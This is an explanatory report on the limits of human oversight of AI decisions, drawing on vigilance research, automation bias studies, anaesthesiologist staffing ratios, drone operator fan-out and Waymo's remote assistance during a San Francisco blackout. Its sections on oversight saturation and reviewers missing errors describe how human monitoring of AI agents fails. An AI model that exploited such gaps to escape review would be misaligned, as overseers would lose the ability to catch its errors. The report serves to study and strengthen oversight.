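# How many AI decisions people can oversee: limits of seniority, expertise and attention

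## What it takes to oversee a decision, and why volume matters

Human oversight of AI means that people watch what an AI system decides or does, and step in when it goes wrong. Hospitals oversee software that reads scans, insurers oversee software that assesses claims, armies oversee software that proposes targets, and programmers oversee AI agents, which carry out tasks with many steps on their own. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. The practice is older than AI. Senior doctors and law partners have long answered for other people's work, and since the Second World War psychologists have studied people who monitor machines.

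An AI system can produce thousands of decisions in the time a person needs to check a handful, and few people know enough to check them properly. How does the quality of checking change as the number of decisions grows, and can anyone still honestly answer for the results?

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes what it takes to oversee a single decision, using the example of a tool that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head. The radiologist overseeing the tool must have access to the scan and the tool's output, notice the sign that something is off, and interpret it correctly. The radiologist also needs permission to overrule the tool, the skill and will to do so, and an intervention that still works at that point. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz and colleagues, 2024) lists four necessary conditions. The overseer needs causal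 power over the outcome, "epistemic access" (roughly, knowing what is going on, including what the tool did), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A radiologist who sees an error but cannot change the report fails the first condition.

Time runs through all of this. Noticing takes time, understanding usually takes more, and an intervention that arrives late may be worth nothing.

### Before, during or after the act

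People can oversee a decision at three different moments, and a growing volume does something different at each.

When an AI's action needs approval, nothing happens until a person agrees. If the reviewer is absent, the action is delayed but does no harm in the meantime, so approval looks like the safest arrangement. As the number of decisions grows, though, either the queue gets longer or reviewers spend less time on each decision.

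Supervision takes place while the system acts. The system carries on unless somebody stops it, so inattention has the same effect as approval. A person who supervises several machines at once has to divide their attention, and may be watching one machine when they should be watching another.

An audit happens after the decisions are made, so it cannot help a patient whose bleed was missed last week. But it can show that the tool misses a certain kind of bleed, and the hospital can then fix or withdraw it. Gaube and colleagues describe a similar idea, "systemic" oversight, which uses data gathered over days or weeks to prevent future harm. Audit also copes best with volume, because the precision of an estimated error rate depends mostly on how many cases the auditor samples and hardly at all on the total number of cases. It works least well for actions that nobody can undo. *Regulating AI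 Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's consequential, irreversible actions may be impossible to roll back.

### Counting the errors that get stopped

A simple identity connects volume with results:

**errors stopped = volume × error rate × coverage × detection rate**

Volume is the number of decisions in a given period, and the error rate is the share of them that are wrong. Coverage is the share of decisions that a person examines. The detection rate is the share of examined wrong decisions that the reviewer recognises as wrong.

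A reviewer who has six hours a day for careful examination (the attention budget) and needs three minutes per decision can examine 120 decisions a day. Suppose, for illustration, that one decision in twenty is wrong and that three minutes are enough to catch 90 percent of the wrong ones. On average, 6 of the 120 decisions are then wrong, and the reviewer stops 5.4 of them and lets 0.6 through.

Now suppose the system produces 1,200 decisions a day, 60 of them wrong. A reviewer who still spends three minutes on each decision can check only 10 percent of them, which stops 5.4 errors and lets 54.6 through. The reviewer could instead spend 18 seconds on every decision. This would stop 18 errors if the detection rate dropped from 90 to 30 percent, but only 3 if it dropped to 5 percent. Checking every decision stops more errors than checking a tenth of them only if the detection rate stays above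 9 percent.

Judged by errors caught per minute of attention, skimming is somewhat better than its reputation. For some errors, such as a missing signature or an absurd dose, a glance catches most of what a long look would. Other errors take a minimum time to detect, and below it the detection rate is practically zero because the reviewer has not finished reading the file. The identity also leaves out responsibility. A reviewer who skips 1,080 decisions leaves a clear record that nobody examined them, whereas a reviewer who skims has approved every decision that was not stopped and is answerable for the errors among them (42 at a detection rate of 30 percent, 57 at 5 percent) after spending only 18 seconds on each decision.

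The formula also assumes that the examined decisions are a random selection and that a reviewer who recognises an error can and does stop it. If the reviewer can pick out the riskier decisions, the error rate among those examined is higher and the reviewer stops more errors in the same time. The formula leaves out correct decisions that reviewers wrongly overturn, a problem Gaube and colleagues also raise when they warn that oversight can introduce new errors.

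### Why the detection rate moves

Two old lines of research suggest that increasing the volume of decisions itself lowers a reviewer's detection rate.

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators kept missing the blips that marked German submarines, and missed more of them the longer they watched, although they were well trained and motivated. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why. He built a clock with a pointer that moved one step every second around a plain white surface, and asked participants to report whenever it skipped a step (Shalev, *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*). The pointer skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in a hundred movements. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter from the US National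 Research Council, accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then more gradually over the rest of a two-hour watch.

Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare events the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate (2025) review some 75 years of research on it in *The vigilance decrement*. They report that in Mackworth's experiments, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or eliminated the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

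People detect a smaller share of signals when events come faster, and *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites experiments in which this held even when researchers kept the proportion of signals constant. The share also falls when signals are rarer. If this second effect carries over to reviewing AI decisions, a system that improves from one error in twenty to one in a thousand will make far fewer errors, but a reviewer will catch a smaller share of them.

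The decrement may not carry over to reading an insurance file, which is not much like watching a dial. The same chapter describes experiments with complicated displays of 6 to 36 signal sources, in which people missed many signals throughout but their performance hardly declined over several hours. Researchers still disagree about what the decrement consists of. Observers may become worse at telling a signal from its background, become more reluctant to report a doubtful one, or stop looking for a while. The cause could matter a lot in practice, because a change in incentives might help a reviewer who has become reluctant to report problems but would not help one who can no longer recognize them.

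Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, is a separate failing that even a fresh reviewer can have. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka had 80 students use a simulated cockpit to track a target and respond to 100 events on gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. Skitka told these students that the aid could fail but that the other instruments never did.

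The aid gave no warning on six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students who had never had one missed 0.18. The first group therefore detected about 59 percent of the events and the second about 97 percent. On six other events, the aid gave a wrong instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times.

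Although the students with the aid were poor at catching its mistakes, they did better overall than those without it, with about 89 percent of responses correct compared with 84 percent. On average, they guessed that the aid announced 81 percent of events, when it announced 94 percent, so blind faith doesn't explain the missed mistakes either.

Skitka then tested remedies with 144 more students. Adding a second crew member made no difference to either kind of error, and neither did telling participants they must verify the aid's output. Training that explained the bias lowered the number of wrong instructions followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not change the number of missed events. The participants were students earning course credit on a simple task, and the second crew member also had multiplication problems to do, so the exact figures call for caution. Still, the results count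 against the idea that adding a second person doubles the protection.

### Rank and knowledge

People often ask for a "senior" person to check what an AI system does. The word covers both seniority, which is rank and the authority to decide that comes with it, and expertise, which is the knowledge needed to tell a right decision from a wrong one in a given field. The two often go together, but a hospital director may have the authority to switch off the CT tool without being able to read the scan. A junior specialist who sees the error at once may lack permission to overrule anything.

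Authority, attention and expertise are limited in different ways. An organisation can grant authority in an afternoon, but if it grants it to everyone, it may no longer be clear who is responsible for what. It can add attention within weeks by hiring more reviewers. Expertise takes years to train, even with a large budget.

Ten reviewers with six hours each could give all 1,200 decisions the three minutes they need. If the nine new reviewers, like the original expert, caught 90 percent of errors, the group would stop 54 out of 60. If the organisation could only find ten people who catch 30 percent, they would stop 18, the same number the single expert stopped by skimming in the example above.

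The usual answer is escalation, in which less expert reviewers pass doubtful cases to an expert. If they pass up one in ten of 1,200 daily decisions, the expert receives 120, a full day's work. At 12,000 decisions a day, the organisation needs ten such experts. Escalation lets each expert cover more decisions, but the number of experts still limits how many the organisation can oversee. It also misses errors that look right to the less expert reviewers, because they don't pass those cases up.

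The supply of experts may even shrink. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of AI erodes the skills that oversight needs, and that people who learn a job with AI from the start may never acquire them. They add that experts also rely too much on AI, particularly just outside their own field, as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. Their position paper draws together studies from several domains and doesn't establish how fast skills erode in any one profession. But if they are right, it is risky to assume that today's pool of experts will still be there in ten years.

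### Fitting the volume to the attention

There are few ways to bring the volume of decisions back within what people can oversee. The most direct is to cap the volume, as the legal limit on cervical smear slides does. An organisation can instead raise the supervisory ratio, so that one person oversees more people or machines at once, as anaesthetists do across operating rooms and remote operators do with drones and driverless cars. This nominally covers more decisions, but the overseer may catch a smaller share of the problems.

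In tiered review, people sort cases by risk and give more time to those where errors seem most likely or most serious. In sampled review, they check a sample to estimate how many errors there are, accepting that they won't catch most of them. Lawyers do this with large sets of documents. A machine can also screen cases first, so that people examine only what it flags, or examine it more closely. This saves the most attention, but people must then rely on the screening machine, because no one will see the errors it misses. A similar problem arises when an agent judges for itself whether to stop and ask, a possibility that Foster (2026) raises in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*. The system being overseen then helps determine which of its decisions people review.

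### Oversight saturation

These limits have become urgent because AI systems no longer produce just one answer at a time for one waiting person. Foster writes that a supervisor may be able to follow one agent in detail, but not hundreds. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents act faster and at greater scale than their human overseers can keep up with. Activity multiplies with the number of agents. Reviewers begin to trust the output too much, and repeated requests for approval lead them to approve by reflex. Users of coding agents know this approval fatigue from permission prompts. In time, reviewers may also lose the knowledge they need to judge the output. All this can be well under way before any visible failure, because a saturated reviewer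 produces a steady stream of approvals, just as a careful one does.

Giving reviewers more time would not always help. When several agents share a task, the reasoning behind a decision is scattered across their records, and the reviewer may have to reconstruct it before judging the decision.

Reid and colleagues propose treating reviewers' attention as a budget. An organisation should set a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk, and when the load exceeds it, the system has to slow down, pause its less important agents or wait for more reviewers. The organisation should also plant known errors among the requests and count how many the reviewers catch. For past cases, they suggest first establishing the right answer with ample time, then comparing it with what overseers catch under their normal load. That comparison would directly measure how far the detection rate falls as volume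 rises.

Hardly anyone has measured how many AI agents a person can oversee. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports that the US standards agency NIST, when it launched an initiative on agents in February 2026, recognised that meaningful real-time oversight of long-running autonomous processes is practically impossible. The same paper finds no published body of validated measures for overseeing several agents at once. Capping each person's load would slow agents to human speed, which *Regulating AI Agents* acknowledges would remove much of the reason for using them. Most research on human oversight of AI is either conceptual or relies on artificial checking tasks, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Measurements of real people with real caseloads come largely from settings that faced the problem earlier, such as operating theatres.

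## Anaesthesia: one senior doctor, several operating rooms

In the most common American arrangement for surgery, the senior doctor responsible for the anaesthetic, an anaesthesiologist, moves between several operating rooms and is out of each one for much of the operation. A nurse anaesthetist (a nurse with specialist training in anaesthesia), an anaesthesiologist assistant or a trainee doctor stays with each patient throughout, under the anaesthesiologist's direction. Hospitals are asking many of these teams to care for more patients as demand for surgery grows, according to the University of Michigan's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist’s workload*.

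Some of this work resembles approval, because a patient who is still awake can wait for the anaesthesiologist, but it becomes supervision once the patient is asleep.

### What the senior doctor must do in person

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, pays for this "medical direction" only on certain conditions. Under CMS's *Services Furnished by Physicians in Providers, Supervising Physicians in Teaching Settings* (2022), a regulation from the agency that runs Medicare, an anaesthesiologist may direct at most four anaesthetics at once. For each patient, the doctor must:

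- examine the patient beforehand
- prescribe the anaesthesia plan
- take part personally in the most demanding stages, including induction (putting the patient to sleep) and emergence (waking the patient) where these apply
- make sure that a qualified person does everything the doctor does not do
- monitor the anaesthetic at frequent intervals
- remain physically present and available for emergencies
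- provide the care needed afterwards.

The doctor alone must also document in the patient's record that all this happened. So the rule sets both a supervisory ratio and the supervisor's duties to each patient. A doctor who takes on a fifth case no longer meets the conditions. Noridian's *Anesthesia and Pain Management*, guidance from a company that processes Medicare claims, calls the looser arrangement "medical supervision". The guidance also limits an anaesthesiologist who is teaching trainee doctors to two cases at once.

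The limit of four is a condition of payment, and hospitals have a financial reason to get close to it. The Medicare Carriers Manual set the doctor's fee for each directed case at half the fee for doing the case alone. At that rate, directing four cases at once brings in twice as much as doing one alone.

### Illness and death at different ratios

Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality*, examined whether patients do worse when their anaesthesiologist covers more operations at once. From the records of 866,453 adults who had major inpatient surgery, excluding heart surgery, at 23 US hospitals between 2010 and 2017, they compared 578,815 people, matched so that each group had similar patients, operations and hospitals.

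Anaesthesiologists sign in and out of each case, so the researchers could calculate the average number of operations a doctor covered during each patient's surgery. For example, if a doctor covers two rooms for the first two hours of a three-hour operation and four for the last hour, the average is 2.67, which puts the patient in the group between two and three.

The anaesthesiologist covered a single operation for 48,555 patients, more than one and up to two for 247,057, more than two and up to three for 216,193, and more than three and up to four for 67,010. The researchers counted how many patients in each group died within 30 days or had serious bleeding, a serious infection, or a serious complication of the heart, lungs, digestive system or urinary system.

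The share of patients who died or had such a complication was 5.06 percent with one to two operations per anaesthesiologist, 5.25 percent with two to three and 5.75 percent with three to four. After adjustment for other differences, the odds were 1.04 times as high with two to three operations as with one to two (95 percent confidence interval 1.01 to 1.08), and 1.15 times as high with three to four (1.09 to 1.21). The abstract gives no rate for patients whose anaesthesiologist covered only their operation. 2 Minute Medicine's *Increasing anesthesiologist coverage responsibilities associated with increased surgical patient mortality*, a summary for clinicians, adds that the odds were 1.10 times as high with three to four operations as with two to three.

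The rise from 5.06 to 5.75 percent means that about one more patient in 145 died or fell seriously ill. If the workload caused the whole rise, it harmed about 460 patients in the most stretched group. The increase at two to three operations is much smaller, about one patient in 530, but that group is over three times as large, so on the same assumption the workload harmed nearly as many patients, about 410.

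### How far to trust the difference

The study did not assign patients to these groups at random. Matching can adjust for age or a recorded heart condition, but not for a scheduler's hunch that a patient is frail. If departments keep the patients they worry about out of rooms where the anaesthesiologist is stretched, the study understates the harm. It overstates the harm if anaesthesiologists cover four rooms mostly on days when the whole hospital is short of staff, because patients also get less attention from ward nurses on those days.

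The study's main comparison starts with anaesthesiologists covering one to two operations at a time, so it cannot show whether a patient benefits from the anaesthesiologist's undivided attention. The group with a single operation might not settle this either, since a doctor may have only one room because the case is difficult. The study also left out operations in which an anaesthesiologist gave the anaesthetic without a team.

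The nurse anaesthetists' association, AANA, has a more basic objection. It cites a 2016 study that found no difference in complication rates between nurse anaesthetists working alone, anaesthesiologists working alone and teams. If so, it is hard to see why the number of rooms per anaesthesiologist should matter. AANA has an interest in this conclusion, and similar averages can hide differences in the patients each group treats. But the objection raises the possibility that the senior doctor contributes little to routine cases and a great deal to a few others.

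Sachin Kheterpal, one of the researchers, told the University of Michigan that covering four rooms is possible, but that anaesthesiologists should reserve it for situations they think are safe and that other researchers need to replicate the findings. The evidence seems good enough to conclude that going from two rooms to four adds some risk for patients. It is weaker on how much risk, and it doesn't establish why patients do worse.

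### When two rooms need the same doctor

One plausible reason is that patients in different rooms sometimes need the doctor at the same time. Suppose each patient needs the doctor 15 percent of the time, independently of the others. With two rooms, both patients need the doctor at once 2.3 percent of the time (0.15 × 0.15). With four rooms, no patient needs the doctor 52.2 percent of the time (0.85⁴), and exactly one does 36.8 percent of the time (4 × 0.15 × 0.85³). Two or more patients need the doctor at once the remaining 11.0 percent of the time.

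| Rooms | No room needs the doctor | Two or more rooms need the doctor | Minutes of clashes in eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72% | 2.3% | 11 |
| 3 | 61% | 6.1% | 29 |
| 4 | 52% | 11.0% | 53 |

Going from two rooms to four makes clashes almost five times as common, because two rooms form only one pair that can clash and four rooms form six. Yet even with four rooms, the doctor is needed less than half of the time. A manager who looked only at how busy the doctor is would conclude that the doctor could cover a fifth room.

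In real hospitals, demands also bunch together. In *Influence of Supervision Ratios by Anesthesiologists on First-case Starts and Critical Portions*, Epstein and Dexter (2012) examined a year of records from 24 operating rooms at a Philadelphia hospital. For every minute, they counted the patients at a stage that required an anaesthesiologist and worked out whether a given number of doctors could have covered them all. They defined a supervision lapse as a period of at least five minutes when there would have been too few doctors.

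With one anaesthesiologist for every two rooms, there would have been at least one lapse on 35 percent of days, and with one for every three, on 99 percent. This is so even if any free anaesthesiologist can help in any room, which makes chance shortages very rare. If 24 rooms each needed an anaesthesiologist 15 percent of the time, independently, more than twelve would need one at once only about 0.001 percent of the time. The lapses came from the timetable, which had the first patients of the day all being anaesthetised at about the same time. On at least 96 percent of days, demand peaked by eight in the morning.

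Without the demands before eight and staff breaks to cover, lapses at one doctor to three rooms fell from 99 to 14 percent of days, and at one to two they disappeared. Hospitals can get some of this benefit by staggering the first operations or bringing in extra anaesthesiologists early. But counting breaks raised the figure at one to three from 14 to 62 percent. Epstein and Dexter conclude that the extra staff needed to cover breaks would offset the savings from having fewer anaesthesiologists.

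A lapse in this sense doesn't necessarily mean that a patient was in danger. Abouleish and Stead replied in a letter that a case sometimes waits until the anaesthesiologist is free, and that colleagues cover for each other. Most of the demands can wait a little, since only about 15 percent of the critical minutes involved a physiological problem such as low oxygen or very low blood pressure, and the rest were mostly planned steps like induction. Some colleagues also told Epstein and Dexter that an experienced nurse anaesthetist doesn't need the doctor in the room for a straightforward induction, as long as the doctor is immediately available. They may well be right medically, but Medicare's rule requires the doctor to take part. When two cases need the doctor at once and no colleague is free, either a patient waits or the doctor misses a step that the record is supposed to confirm.

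Clashes may explain some of the harm that Burns and colleagues found, but their study did not measure them. An average of three rooms over a whole operation doesn't show whether the doctor was absent when needed. The doctor may also have checked on each patient less often, or known less about them.

### Surgeons who run two operations

Senior surgeons sometimes divide their time in a similar way. In overlapping surgery, junior surgeons begin the less critical parts of one operation while the senior surgeon completes the critical parts of another next door. Pandit, Ramachandran and Pandit (2022), in *Double trouble with double-booking*, distinguish this from concurrent surgery, in which the senior surgeon leaves even during critical parts. The line between the two is partly a matter of opinion. Massachusetts General Hospital paid more than $33 million in settlements, without admitting liability,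 over how it scheduled such operations.

The largest studies have not found clear harm on average. *Association of overlapping surgery with perioperative outcomes* (Sun et al., 2019) compared 66,430 operations at eight US centres, of which 8,224 overlapped (Mathias, 2019, *Association of overlapping surgery with outcomes*). Among patients whose operations overlapped, 1.9 percent died in hospital and 12.8 percent had complications, compared with 1.6 percent and 11.8 percent of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. Overlapping operations took longer, 204 minutes compared with 173.

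This is less reassuring than it may seem. The one-point difference in complications is larger than the 0.7 points that Burns and colleagues found between their one-to-two and three-to-four groups, though the two studies counted different outcomes. The surgical study had far fewer patients, and a difference of that size could not be distinguished from chance. Among high-risk patients, deaths were more common with overlap (5.8 versus 4.7 percent), as were complications (29.2 versus 27.0 percent). Complications were also more common in overlapping coronary bypass operations, according to Harvard Gazette's *With two major exceptions overlapping surgeries are safe overall* (2019).

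A later study of 87,000 cases even linked overlap with fewer complications. Lynde, Mlaver and colleagues (2023), in *Comment on Impact of the Percentage of Overlapping Surgery on Patient Outcomes*, take this as a sign that the analysis was incomplete. The study did not adjust for patients' existing illnesses, and a surgeon who is worried about a patient is unlikely to schedule a second operation at the same time. Choosing cases this way makes the results hard to interpret, but it may also be why overlap often goes well. Surgeons can decide in advance which cases to leave partly to a junior and when the critical parts will fall, whereas an anaesthesiologist cannot plan when a patient's blood pressure will suddenly drop.

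Overlap also adds few operations. Pandit and colleagues collected three studies in which a senior surgeon working across two rooms completed 5, 8 and 5 operations, compared with 3, 7 and 4 on an ordinary list in one room. Two separate lists would have completed 6, 14 and 8. The one or two extra operations may still be worth having if the hospital has spare rooms but cannot find another senior surgeon.

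### From nurse anaesthetists to AI agents

The same calculation of how often requests overlap applies to anyone who has to help several people or machines, and it underlies the formulas engineers use to set the number of machines per operator. Bunching could be worse with AI agents than in the Philadelphia hospital, because copies of the same model may all get stuck on the same unfamiliar problem, or all stop at once when a service they depend on fails. A team that plans for the average number of requests will then have too few people to respond, although it can copy the hospitals' remedy and stagger the start of large jobs.

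The figure of four operating rooms per senior doctor does not carry over to AI oversight. Every patient in the study by Burns and colleagues had a trained person at the bedside who watched only that patient, could begin treatment, and could call for help. Deaths and complications increased despite this. An AI agent usually has nobody watching it in this way. If it doesn't recognise its own mistake, it won't call for help, so its supervisor may get few calls, and few at the same time, while errors go through.

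Unlike an anaesthetic, many AI tasks can stop for an hour without hurting anybody. One person might reasonably oversee far more than four agents doing such tasks, provided the agents actually stop and wait.

The form of the Medicare rule may be more useful to copy than its number. A limit of ten agents per reviewer means little unless the policy also specifies what the reviewer must personally do for each task, because the time those duties take determines whether one person can oversee ten. The lower maximum for teaching also ties the ratio to the competence of the people supervised. An organisation could likewise start with few agents per reviewer and add more only after planting faults to test how often the agents ask for help when they need it.

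## Drones and driverless cars: how many machines one operator can supervise

Medicare set its limit of four operating rooms by rule. Engineers who work on robots and drones have tried to calculate an equivalent limit from how long a machine can work alone and how long a person needs to help it.

### The fan-out estimate

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, describe a simple robot that drives in whatever direction the user sets until it reaches an obstacle, then stops and waits. While it drives, the user can attend to another robot. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working properly again. Together they give the "fan-out", an estimate of how many robots one person can operate:

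**fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1**

If a robot can work alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, the fan-out is 9 ÷ 1 + 1 = 10. An operator working without a break can spend a minute on each of the other nine robots and get back to the first just as it needs help again, so no robot has to wait.

Interaction time also tends to grow with the number of robots. The operator has to choose which robot to help, work out its situation, plan what it should do and turn the plan into commands. Olsen and Goodrich think that working out the situation after each switch probably limits fan-out more than anything else. Better robots may therefore help less than expected from the formula. Doubling neglect time to 18 minutes raises fan-out to 19 if interaction time stays at one minute, but only to 13 if the extra robots increase interaction time to a minute and a half.

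### Machines that wait

Real machines do not take turns so neatly. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore add the time a machine spends waiting for help:

**fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1**

The correction adds waiting time to interaction time. If the robots in the example wait two minutes on average, the estimate falls from ten to 9 ÷ 3 + 1 = 4. Cummings and Mitchell intend the result as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many machines a person could control.

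A machine may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs attention. To measure both kinds of delay, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them officers or officer trainees, supervise four simulated drones on missions against air defences. The drones flew themselves along planned routes, and the operators dealt with unexpected changes.

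Once an operator had selected a drone with a problem, solving it took an average of 82 seconds. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds when the operator was busy with another drone, but 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed the problem. A delay counted as unnoticed only if the operator was doing nothing else at the time, so these operators had attention to spare but did not know which drone needed it.

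Including the waits lowered the estimated capacity by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the software that supported the operator. The drop was 36 percent even with software that armed and fired the drones' weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Another version warned of busy periods and suggested schedule changes, but under a heavy workload its users became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and overlooked drones that needed them. Only three people used each version, so the comparison between versions is tentative, but the experiment gives a good reason to distrust the formula that leaves out the waits.

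### Why queues form while the operator still has free time

Requests to an operator sometimes coincide, as they do for an anaesthesiologist with several rooms, and then all but one have to wait. An operator who is busy 70 percent of the time therefore may not be able to take on almost half as much work again, even with 30 percent of the time free.

In the simplest queueing model, requests arrive at random and one operator answers them in order, with the time per answer varying randomly. If ρ is the share of time the operator is busy, the average wait before help begins is ρ/(1−ρ) times the average answer time. The wait equals the average answer time when the operator is busy 50 percent of the time, and is 2.3 times as long at 70 percent, 9 times at 90 percent and 19 times at 95 percent. Going from 70 to 90 percent means the operator does 29 percent more work, but the machines wait almost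 four times as long.

This model assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate however many are already waiting. With a fixed group of machines, waits are shorter than the model predicts, because a waiting machine sends no new requests. The table shows the fixed-group results for the robots in the example, with times that vary randomly around averages of nine minutes and one minute.

| Machines | Operator busy | Average wait | Corrected fan-out at that wait |
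|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 39% | 21 seconds | 7.6 |
| 6 | 56% | 43 seconds | 6.2 |
| 7 | 64% | 58 seconds | 5.6 |
| 10 | 83% | 2 minutes | 4.0 |

The waiting time in the corrected formula depends on how many machines the operator already supervises. With four machines, the waits are short enough to allow more, but with seven they are too long, so the estimate is six. The calculation assumes that the operator notices every request immediately.

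### Eight, twelve or sixteen missiles

Queues would form even if the operator never tired or made a mistake. Cummings and Guerlain tested operators' own performance by having 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated Tomahawk missiles at a time. The missiles flew themselves. Cummings's *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* describes how operators watched a map on one screen and used another to redirect missiles when the situation changed. They also answered questions by instant message, such as how many missiles would have hit their targets by a certain time.

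With 16 missiles, the operators did significantly worse on three measures of performance and knew less about what was going on. The results also supported the idea that performance falls noticeably once operators are busy more than 70 percent of the time, and Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies that support the same figure. A manager who plans for operators to be busy 90 percent of the time therefore gets longer queues and worse decisions.

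The researchers had repeatedly told operators that redirecting missiles came first and messages last, but many unexpectedly answered every message before turning to an urgent redirection. These operators tended to score lower overall. The correlation was moderate and Cummings calls the analysis exploratory, but the finding suggests that operators don't reliably take the most important task first, as a good queue would require.

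Twelve missiles is a lot for one operator to supervise by the standards of this research. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni et al., 2007) compared simulation studies in which one person controlled several machines. Operators managed one or two drones when they did much of the navigation or mission work themselves, four or five when software helped to navigate and proposed plans for approval, and eight to twelve when software did all the navigation. In one study, operators grew so used to accepting the drones' usually correct proposals that they approved more attacks on things that were not targets.

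The number of drones one operator can supervise also depends on which of the operator's tasks a study includes. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* concludes that one experienced operator can supervise up to 15 drones if the only task is to monitor their technical condition. In *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, operators also analysed sensor data and assigned drones to tasks. They coped fairly well with three drones but found more than six harder, partly because the drones affected one another, which the fan-out formula does not account for.

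### Forty-three robotaxis per person

Driverless taxis operate at much higher ratios. Waymo's statement *Advice, not control* (17 February 2026) reports about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent.

But not all the vehicles are driving at once. The fleet covers over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 an hour. If the cars average 15 to 20 miles an hour, about 1,200 to 1,600 are on the road at a typical moment, or 17 to 23 per agent. Waymo was one of seven companies that wrote to US Senator Edward Markey (2026) about their remote staff, and it said that it treats its actual ratios as confidential.

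According to Waymo's letter, a car sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, and any available agent with the right certification answers. Agents do not watch the cars between requests. An agent may check whether the car is clean or suggest a path around an obstacle, usually within seconds, and is then available again. The car's software can reject the advice, and it resolves most requests itself before an agent answers. A specialised team in the United States deals with collisions and the police. Tesla also lets its operators drive a car remotely as a last resort, at no more than 10 miles an hour, and an operator who is driving one car can hardly help others.

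Short answers make the high ratio of cars to agents less surprising. Waymo does not publish how often its cars request help. If an answer takes 30 seconds and agents should be busy at most 70 percent of the time, each agent can answer 84 requests an hour. That is enough for 23 cars that each send a request about every 16 minutes.

The agents answer requests from cars, which is a different job from monitoring them. A person who monitors 23 cars has to notice a problem in any of them, and is prone to the lapses that Cummings and Mitchell measured with only four drones. An agent who answers a request knows which car to look at and can give it full attention. But the agent sees only the situations that the car's software picks out, and Waymo states in its letter that requests are not meant to help avoid collisions in real time. Counting all 23 cars as "supervised" by this person would be misleading,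 because no human examines most of their driving.

Even when an agent does look, a quick answer can be wrong. All seven companies told Senator Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but his office points out that a federal investigation into a Waymo incident casts doubt on this.

### When many cars need help at once

Sharing requests among a large pool of agents almost eliminates the waits that occur when requests happen to bunch together. If 70 agents are each busy 90 percent of the time, any of them can take any request, and each answer takes 30 seconds, a car waits about one second on average for an agent. With a single agent who is equally busy, the average wait is four and a half minutes. Waymo's agents hold different certifications, so not every agent can take every request, but the advantage of pooling is still large.

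It disappears when many cars need help for the same reason, much as the first operations of the morning overwhelmed a whole department of anaesthesiologists. The 70 agents can answer 140 requests a minute, and they receive 126 when they are busy 90 percent of the time. If requests double to 252 a minute, about 340 are waiting after three minutes, and a new one waits more than two minutes.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put traffic signals out across San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog. In some cases, the delayed answers added to the congestion.

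According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, at least three Waymo cars also got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. At a city hearing, Waymo said that the surge had also made it slower to answer calls on its phone line for emergency crews.

Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. The company eventually directed its cars to pull over and park, and Smart Cities Dive reports that it later began updating them to account for regional power cuts. Missy Cummings, who worked out the waiting-time correction with Mitchell, argued that the outage showed that remote assistance needs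 to be regulated, according to Aaj TV's *Waymo’s outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*.

The companies' safety case relies on a car being able to stop somewhere safe if nobody answers its request for help. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that an unanswered request should not affect safety because the truck can pull off the freeway. That is reasonable for a single vehicle, but dozens of stopped cars become an obstacle on a crowded street, and some robotaxis in San Francisco blocked others. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that someone may then have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately.

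Zoox, another robotaxi company, monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer cars available when they have too much to do. This limits how many requests they receive before the queue gets too long. It probably works better for a gradual rise in demand than for a sudden blackout, when the cars are already on the road.

### Problems that the machine does not recognise

All these high ratios depend on the machine detecting when it needs help. When it does, the operator no longer has to search for problems, so the 264-second delays in the drone experiment should largely disappear. Hiring more agents won't help with problems the machine misses, because the agents receive no request.

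Olsen and Goodrich saw a mild version of this with their robots. Users sometimes noticed that a robot was heading into a dead end while its own measure still showed good progress. Unlike Waymo's agents, these users were watching, so they could step in.

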